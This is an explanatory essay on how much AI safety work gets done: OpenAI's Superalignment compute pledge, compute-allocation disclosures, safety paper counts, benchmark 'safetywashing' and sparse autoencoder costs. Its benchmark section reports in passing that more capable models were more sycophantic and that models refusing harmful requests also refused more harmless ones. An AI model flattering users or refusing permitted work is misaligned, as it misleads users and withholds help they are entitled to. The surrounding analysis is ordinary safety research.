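The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. That is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which is how many people remember the promise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of each year in H100 equivalents, a unit based on the power of one widely used Nvidia chip. The July 2023 amount isn't public, so the table below uses the estimate for the end of 2023 and shows how much compute the pledge would provide under each reading.

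| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100 equivalents) | Pledge as 20% in every year | Pledge as 5% a year for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

On the generous reading, OpenAI would set aside 20,000 chips' worth of compute for four years, which would have been just over 1% of its compute by the end of 2025. On the other reading, the share would have been 0.3%. "Secured" might also cover chips that OpenAI had under contract but hadn't yet received, in which case the pledge was larger than the table shows. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so any fixed amount that sounded enormous in 2023 would have become a small share of its total within two or three years. A fixed percentage of current compute would have grown along with the company.

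*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Instead, the team got a much smaller allocation from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budget meetings, the leadership routinely refused. One of the sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of it in the fourth.

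Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member, who could also have been one of Kahn's sources. The best corroboration is from Leike, who wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman and then lost influence as Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

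Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the team's members into its wider research effort. The team had published some work, including December 2023 experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that the company was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But it also described the Superalignment team as the company's chief bet on basic research into the problem, and it promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, which is much narrower than safety in general. The pledge is far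 easier to meet if ordinary safety testing of current products counts.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as written. Nobody outside the company can check, because it hasn't published how much compute it had secured, how much it has used so far, or what it counts toward the promise. The refused requests are more informative about safety research in 2023 and 2024 than the percentage is, because they show that at least one well-known safety team wanted more compute than it got, which a low share alone would not show.

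### What other companies disclose

OpenAI has since become more open about other things. In November 2026 it published measurements of how well its successive models predict text, which are a rough guide to the strength of their pre-training. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* welcomes this as a real sacrifice, since it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The company has also begun publishing reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. These disclosures help outsiders follow the models' capabilities and behaviour, but they don't show what share of computing power goes to safety.

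Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a share either. Outsiders also lack a good figure for the total compute used by DeepMind or Meta's AI lab. Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rents much of this to other companies and uses some of the rest for products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half goes to DeepMind. Meta's AI lab similarly shares chips with the systems that choose advertisements and posts. A safety percentage from either company would be ambiguous unless the company specified which AI compute it was counting.

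Even if every company published a percentage, the figures might not be comparable. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating them, according to Business Today. A company that counted all dual-purpose work as safety would report a higher share than Anthropic for the same work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a common definition that would still work if companies tried to game it. They would rather label some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as safety, and they don't worry much about activities that use little compute. This approach is sensible for limiting how fast models improve, but it would be a poor way to measure how much safety research is going on, because it would miss some of that research by design.

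*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to each use, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that there are no chips they can't see. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Auditors would therefore also have to find out why a company is training a model.

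*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of such a report. In it, 19% of compute goes to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that guard against misuse, 64% to capabilities research and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. Research other than capabilities is then about 6% of all research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure, but the full breakdown also shows how much compute goes to misuse classifiers and how much is idle. No frontier company appears to publish a breakdown this complete.

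## How much published research is about safety, and what counts?

Outsiders can't see how a company uses its chips, but they can read published papers. At ten leading AI conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share depends heavily on what counts as safety. Two counts both put it at about 3% over several years but differ in which papers they include.

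### Safety papers at the main conferences

The rise from 0.5% to 6.4% comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a paper mainly about how rarely safety research deals with racism. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They used a language model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into safety, ethics, reliability or everything else. Safety meant understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1% of the total.

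A model from another developer labeled a sample of the papers to test the original labels. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics for 98% of the sample. They agreed on whether the concern was central enough for only 85%, and much of that agreement could be chance.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three of the same conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, with 55,794 papers. Its results are similar:

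| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | no count | 999 (8.3%) |

Both counts used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and nearly identical categories, so they probably share some mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But in both, the steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, and misclassification alone is unlikely to explain growth this large.

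Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had such a link. This helps explain why the number of papers has grown so much faster than the number of staff. Safety papers at these conferences increased 29-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the technical safety field's headcount, at its fitted growth rate of 21% a year, would increase only 2.6-fold in five years. Many university researchers have evidently taken up the subject, and some may have started to describe their existing work as safety.

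### Why interpretability's share fell

According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and understanding, a category that also includes a few papers on monitoring, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The number of papers in the category grew about 22-fold, from about 19 to about 417, but its share fell because safety research as a whole grew 38-fold.

Work on attacking and constraining language models grew faster, rising from 18% of safety papers to 60% as companies released chatbots that researchers could try to break. The share on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, even though the number of papers rose slightly, from six to about eight.

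As a share of all accepted papers, interpretability rose from 0.3% to 2.1%. The starting point for the fall is unreliable, since each paper in 2020 counted for three percentage points. The size of the fall probably also depends on how papers are classified. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Silva and Oduro put robustness work on narrow image models under reliability, which removes much of the early work that would otherwise have lowered interpretability's share.

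Interpretability is the largest topic in both counts, with 761 and 657 papers. It accounts for about a third of safety papers in the larger count and about a fifth of technical safety staff in the September 2025 tally. So it may get too little effort compared with capabilities, but there is little sign in the published record that other safety topics have crowded it out.

### Counting beyond the conferences

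The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a much broader definition that includes almost anything people commonly link to AI safety or security. It trained a model to find such articles in a very large database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles published from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest was growing too.

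The broader definition gives a lower percentage than the conferences had in 2025, partly because its data stop in 2023, before the steepest rise. The conference share was only 1.5% that year. The percentage is also lower because it is a share of AI research published almost anywhere, not just at the most selective venues.

ETO's *AI safety* has newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, in which American organisations account for 21% of safety articles and Chinese ones for 12%. Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. The data leave out articles published only in Chinese, so China's share is probably somewhat too low.

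Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts only research on frontier safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the preceding half-year. The monthly figure was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A nearly fourfold increase in about two years is unlikely to be explained by unusual months alone. The number of key research groups also rose, from 11 to 28, of which 20 are at universities. Independent Chinese groups had hardly any money during this period, so a rising paper count doesn't imply that funding outside the established institutions has improved.

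### Companies that publish little

Paper counts are a particularly poor guide to how much safety work companies do. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers in the three-conference count, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, even though Anthropic had the most technical safety staff of the three in the 2025 tally. This is partly because Anthropic is younger, but also because much safety work appears in reports, blog posts and preprints (papers released without peer review), which conference counts leave out. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, founded the online journal *Distill* partly because conferences mostly reward papers that set records on benchmarks.

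ETO's ranking of companies by number of safety articles is even stranger. Microsoft has 326 and IBM 241, and the German engineering company Robert Bosch is in the top ten with 93. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't in the top ten. Bosch surely doesn't put more effort into making advanced AI safe than Anthropic does, so the ranking is a poor measure of that effort.

The distortion is probably worse for capabilities, because secret training methods rarely appear in conference papers. In 2025 there were about 15 other papers for every safety paper at the ten conferences, while the ratio of capabilities to safety spending at four frontier companies was roughly 67 to 1 before counting safety compute. It is a coincidence that the 6.4% share of papers is close to the 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in one week of July 2026, because the share of papers mostly reflects what university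 researchers write about.

### Work that is both

Some research is hard to classify as safety or capabilities even when it is published. Training on human preferences is the best-known example. People who compare two answers usually prefer the more competent one, so a model trained on their choices learns competence along with good behaviour.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to settle such cases by measurement. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.

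They then used a rank correlation to check whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A value of 1 means that the two measures rank the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
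| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising strong models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising strong models | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 0.62 |
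| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and five of the benchmarks in the table correlate with general capability at least that strongly. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly each one correlates with capability.

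Some safety measures correlated negatively with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, for example, so ordinary progress was making sycophancy worse. Reducing sycophancy is therefore much better evidence of distinct safety work than improving on a measure that rises with capability.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove that a property is irrelevant to safety. A model that knows more medicine will give less dangerous medical advice, which is a real gain even though it would have come without safety work. The method also compares different models, so it can't show how preference training changes any one model. It does show that a higher MT-Bench score is poor evidence that a developer has done safety work.

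### What later studies found

Later work supports the central worry but complicates the method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

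In one version of the bias benchmark BBQ, for example, a model is told that Maria and John go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and scores on this version correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This version is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models.

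Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and this pattern was distinct from general capability. A company that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests can therefore look safer by making the model less useful.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between safety and capability scores can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The benchmark's official score has a worse problem, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real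 models. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished among 18 models (0.02). This is a reason for some caution about the exact values in *Safetywashing* too, since they come from 26 models.

There is also a more basic disagreement about whether safety should be independent of capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon. GPT-2 is harmless in this respect because of its limited ability rather than any alignment research.

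### Does interpretability make models stronger?

Interpretability is also hard to classify as safety research, because a company that understands its models better may use that knowledge to build stronger ones. This side effect is called spillover. Olah, then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI, discussed it online with other researchers in 2019. He accepted that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities somewhat, but he bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

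His argument depended on whether people who understand their models can outdo people who rely on trial and error. If they can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move towards designing models deliberately, which should help a lot with alignment. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up capabilities much, and researchers can still use it to check finished models for problems.

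One objection to Olah's position is that people might understand enough to build very capable systems but not enough to make them safe. One participant imagined a case in which opaque methods never reach general intelligence, while partly understood designs reach it without being reliable enough to align. A defender of Olah's position replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque methods were already doing well. Developers have since built far more capable models without understanding most of what happens inside them, which supports the reply.

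It doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Another participant pointed out that people who build models by trial and error would read the interpretability papers and search more efficiently. They would then build a stronger model that nobody understands, even though researchers understood the old ones well.

A third participant suggested that knowing what a trained model's weights do is good for safety, whereas knowing why a design or training method works mainly helps capabilities. Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. Researchers learn little more from a typical experiment than whether the error went up or down, but they might see what is missing by looking inside the model. In one image-recognition network, his team found that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature formed in one specific place, which suggested adding neurons there. Meanwhile, someone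 else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

The example suggests that spillover was small in 2019, but it might not stay small. Olah had asked leading researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability research would speed up a lot once they could use it this way, and it would then also start to help capabilities. If so, the low spending on interpretability is weak evidence that spillover is still limited, because companies would pay for a tool that reliably made their models stronger.

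### How the definition changes the ratio

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) define safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords, had a language model check the matches, and found 2,874 papers purely on safety. That is 2.8%, close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%.

But when Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels on 1,882 of these safety papers, only 27.3% counted as safety under their own definition. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary models, or used words such as "safe" in a different technical sense. If the same percentage held for all 2,874 papers, only about 785 would remain. The ratio of other papers to safety papers would go from 35 to 1 to about 130 to 1, without anyone having done any more or less research. (The two totals are similar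 because Silva and Oduro also count many papers that this list doesn't include.)

The same thing happens within Silva and Oduro's own collection of 69,290 papers:

| What counts | Papers | Other papers for each one counted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | 6,408 | 10 |
| Safety, after the first pass | 3,172 | 21 |
| Safety, after the second pass | 2,182 | 31 |
| The same, without alignment training | 1,784 | 38 |
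| The same, also without interpretability | 1,023 | 67 |
| Interpretability alone | 761 | 90 |
| Four topics closest to catastrophic risk | 28 | 2,500 |

The four topics in the last row are biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems, and control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do). Companies and government institutes do a good deal of this work without submitting it to conferences, so the 2,500 to 1 ratio reflects where people publish more than how much of this work they do.

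Counting all alignment training as capabilities research raises the ratio only from 31 to 38. Also excluding interpretability, because of spillover, raises it to 67. These differences are large, but choosing another subject, such as ethics or catastrophic risk, changes the ratio more. The "other papers" in every row also include a lot of work unrelated to frontier models, such as learning theory and scientific applications, so even the 90 to 1 for interpretability isn't a ratio of capabilities research to interpretability research.

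## What would it cost to interpret a model as thoroughly as it is trained?

For a single model, researchers can compare the compute used to train it with the compute needed to find out what it learned. The best-documented method for such a calculation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a model's activations into parts a person may be able to name. For a medium-sized model, finding 100 million such parts in every layer would take roughly as much compute as the original training, though the true figure could be a twentieth of that or more than ten times as much. Researchers would still have to work out what the parts do.

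### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers learn very little from knowing that such a neuron is active, which limits the obvious approach of interpreting a network by finding out what each neuron responds to. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

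The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, and the hypothesis is that a model stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Two neurons can store five concepts, for example, if each concept has its own combination of values:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
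| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

On a graph, these are five evenly spaced points on a circle. Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron B, for example, is positive for both apples and hearts. But the pair of values identifies the concept, as long as only one concept is present. If a text mentions a dog and a heart together, the values add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which is the pattern for apple at 62% strength, so the rest of the network receives the same input in both cases.

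Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur at once. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which a network with 30 neurons was trained to represent 400 features. When many features were present at once, the network gave one neuron to each of 30 features and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at one stage five for every two neurons. A real model has thousands of values per layer, which leaves room for a huge number of patterns that hardly interfere with each other.

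Sparse autoencoders depend on something like superposition being true, but superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls it a hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons, and some 2026 research challenges it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers begin by running a large amount of text through the model and recording the activations at one place, often the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token gives a list of numbers, x. They shuffle these lists so that the autoencoder doesn't learn patterns that come only from the order of the text.

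The encoder then turns x into a much longer list with one number for each feature. It has a set of weights w and an offset b for every feature i, and it sets negative results to zero:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Most of the results should be zero, so that a handful of features account for each token. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. Each feature has a direction d, which is a pattern of activations like a row in the table above, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features plus a constant c:

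x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, where λ sets the penalty's weight and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would need to mean anything.

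The penalty builds in an assumption about how models store information. In the two-neuron example, the values 0.19 and 0.59 could come from a dog and a heart, or from a faint apple. Both reconstruct the values perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the dog and heart and only 0.62λ for the apple. Training therefore favours the apple, even if the text was about a dog and a heart.

This penalty is also known to make the active features come out too weak. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped it and kept only the k strongest features for each token. Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly given each feature its own threshold and penalized the number of features that pass.

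The finished features are numbered but not labeled. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Google DeepMind (2024) shows a feature that responds to words such as "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and labels it as related to idioms. In a small Anthropic model with 512 neurons, one feature responded to the word "God" and made "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely to come next. The neuron that contributed most to this feature had seemed to respond mainly to non-English text.

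A label based on reading examples is still a guess, so researchers also test it by changing the feature's value and watching the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### Anthropic's 34 million features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

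| Features in the autoencoder | Dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The autoencoder had about 12 million working features, not the often-quoted 34 million, and some of those only divided more finely a concept that the smallest autoencoder had already found. Its reconstruction used fewer than 300 features per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

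The list was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion live features. When a rarer concept has no feature of its own, the model may still represent it by combining several common features.

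Under this rule, finding every feature would take a great deal of compute. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect the number of tokens needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, so compute would grow with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would also require 83 times as many tokens, and so nearly 7,000 times the compute, for one place in the model.

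Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding the full set of features across all layers with their methods would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They call this untenable and conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms.

In Anthropic's 34-million-feature run, almost two-thirds of the features were dead, meaning they never activated. This inefficiency turned out to be fixable within weeks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed how the encoder's weights are initialized and added a term to the loss that brings dead features back into use. Only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead. Avoiding dead features on the scale of Anthropic's run would cut the capacity needed nearly threefold.

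### OpenAI's scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. They also trained many smaller ones to see how the error falls as compute rises. The conference version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives this fit:

unexplained share = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

C is the compute for the autoencoder as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The unexplained share is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation.

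The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, the unexplained share is about 19%, and with all of it, about 15%. Halving the part of the error that responds to compute takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute. If reconstruction error were a good measure of understanding, the exponent *b* in the formula for returns to effort would be below 0.1, near the bottom of the range found in studies of other fields. However, the fit comes from autoencoders that used tiny fractions of GPT-4's compute, so extending it this far is speculative.

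The 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A separate fit, based on the number of features, implies a larger remainder of about 20% when 32 features can be active at once and 16% when 512 can. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected any remainder. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise, or may have a structure that this kind of autoencoder can't represent. Leaving out noise would be harmless, but a safety researcher might need to see any structure the autoencoder misses.

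A small error in the activations can also make the output much worse. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. The 10% figure is more informative, because deleting the activations harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

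With the same number of active features, larger models needed more features in total to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced that error less. The cost of interpretation could therefore rise faster than model size.

The researchers belonged to Superalignment, the OpenAI team that had trouble getting the compute it asked for. They report that they didn't have enough compute to train the largest autoencoder until it stopped improving.

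### Google DeepMind's autoencoders for every layer

Anthropic and OpenAI both concentrated on one place in each model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of two small models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, at three places per layer. It also covers a few layers of a larger model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Most of the autoencoders have only 16,000 to 131,000 features each.

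The project used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Training one autoencoder of the common 131,000-feature size took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, or about a day for its 8 billion tokens. A university could afford one such run. The project was expensive because it repeated the training for every place in the model and for several levels of sparsity, producing over 2,000 autoencoders.

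The project also needed a lot of storage, about 20 pebibytes in total. Recording activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to five models with up to 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders at every layer have up to about 256,000 features, and four layers per model also have versions with a million. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion parameters, far more than the models themselves have.

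The newer release also includes tools that follow features from layer to layer, because a model can spread one feature over several layers. If every calculation is done, the compute for these tools grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues skipped calculations with inactive features, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters in the tools still grows with the square. They built the versions that span every layer for only the two smallest models, the larger of which has a billion parameters.

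Anthropic trained a large autoencoder on one layer, while DeepMind covered every layer with far fewer features at each. An estimate of the cost of thorough interpretation has to assume an autoencoder as large as Anthropic's at every layer.

### A worked estimate

This calculation is an illustration with round numbers, not a measurement of any real project. Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

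6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose that the model's residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide and that each autoencoder has 100 million features. The encoder and the decoder each need 8,192 weights per feature, or about 1.6 trillion weights together, which is 23 times as many as the model has. Training one autoencoder on 10 billion tokens takes

6 × (1.64 × 10¹²) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

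Doing this for 80 layers takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.25 times as much as training the model. Running the model to collect the activations adds only about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for all the layers. Storing the activations at four bytes per number would take about 26 petabytes, less than a quarter of what Gemma Scope 2 needed.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | FLOP | Compared with training the model |
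|---|---|---|
| 100 million features, 10 billion tokens | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 times |
| The same, skipping inactive features | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.21 times |
| The same, with one autoencoder for every four layers | 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.05 times |
| 100 million features, 132 billion tokens, no shortcuts | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 16 times |
| 1 billion features, 100 billion tokens, no shortcuts | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 125 times |

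The second row uses a shortcut that DeepMind borrowed from Gao and colleagues. An autoencoder has to check every feature to find the active ones, but it can skip the inactive ones in most of the remaining steps. This reduces compute by a factor of six at most. The third row assumes that neighbouring layers are similar enough to share an autoencoder, an approach that *Group-SAE* (2024) explores. Researchers can also save compute by starting from an existing autoencoder, as McDougall and colleagues did when they adapted the autoencoders for their original models to the chat versions.

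The table includes the fourth row because 10 billion tokens may be far too few. OpenAI used 40 billion for 16 million features, and the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew with the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, 100 million features would need about 132 billion tokens, and that is probably too low because OpenAI's run stopped early. The last row follows Anthropic's rule for concepts that occur once in a billion tokens. Covering three places per layer, as DeepMind did, would roughly triple the estimate in any row.

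The basic estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $14 million if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Anthropic spends that much on training, research and internal use in about ten hours. The version with a billion features would cost about $1.4 billion, a large expense even for a frontier company, and frontier models may well be larger than the one in the example.

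### Why equal compute wouldn't bring equal understanding

More compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting text, which is close to what its developer wants. It also reliably lowers an autoencoder's loss, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the features explain more. An autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own feature, which would explain nothing. Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their measurements but made the features harder to interpret. Automatic interpretability scores don't solve this problem, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that they can't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

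Checking a feature's label takes work that the compute estimate leaves out. One of Anthropic's features responded to a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have represented typing errors or Python. The researchers found that it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code. They then forced it on while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they strongly suppressed it while the model read faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

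If such a check took only one minute, checking 100 million features would take one person about 830 working years, and doing this for each of 80 layers would take more than 66,000. The 122 people who worked at interpretability organisations in September 2025 would need over 500 years to check all the layers. Language models can label features much faster, but their labels need checking too. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One automatic method gives the label "stop" a high score because it covers all of those cases, though it also covers many others where the feature is inactive. Using GPT-4 to test for such overly broad labels was extremely expensive.

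Even the famous features don't fit their names exactly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were almost all about the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and landmarks. The name fits the strong activations, which affect the output most, but a monitor that treated every activation as a mention of the bridge would usually be wrong.

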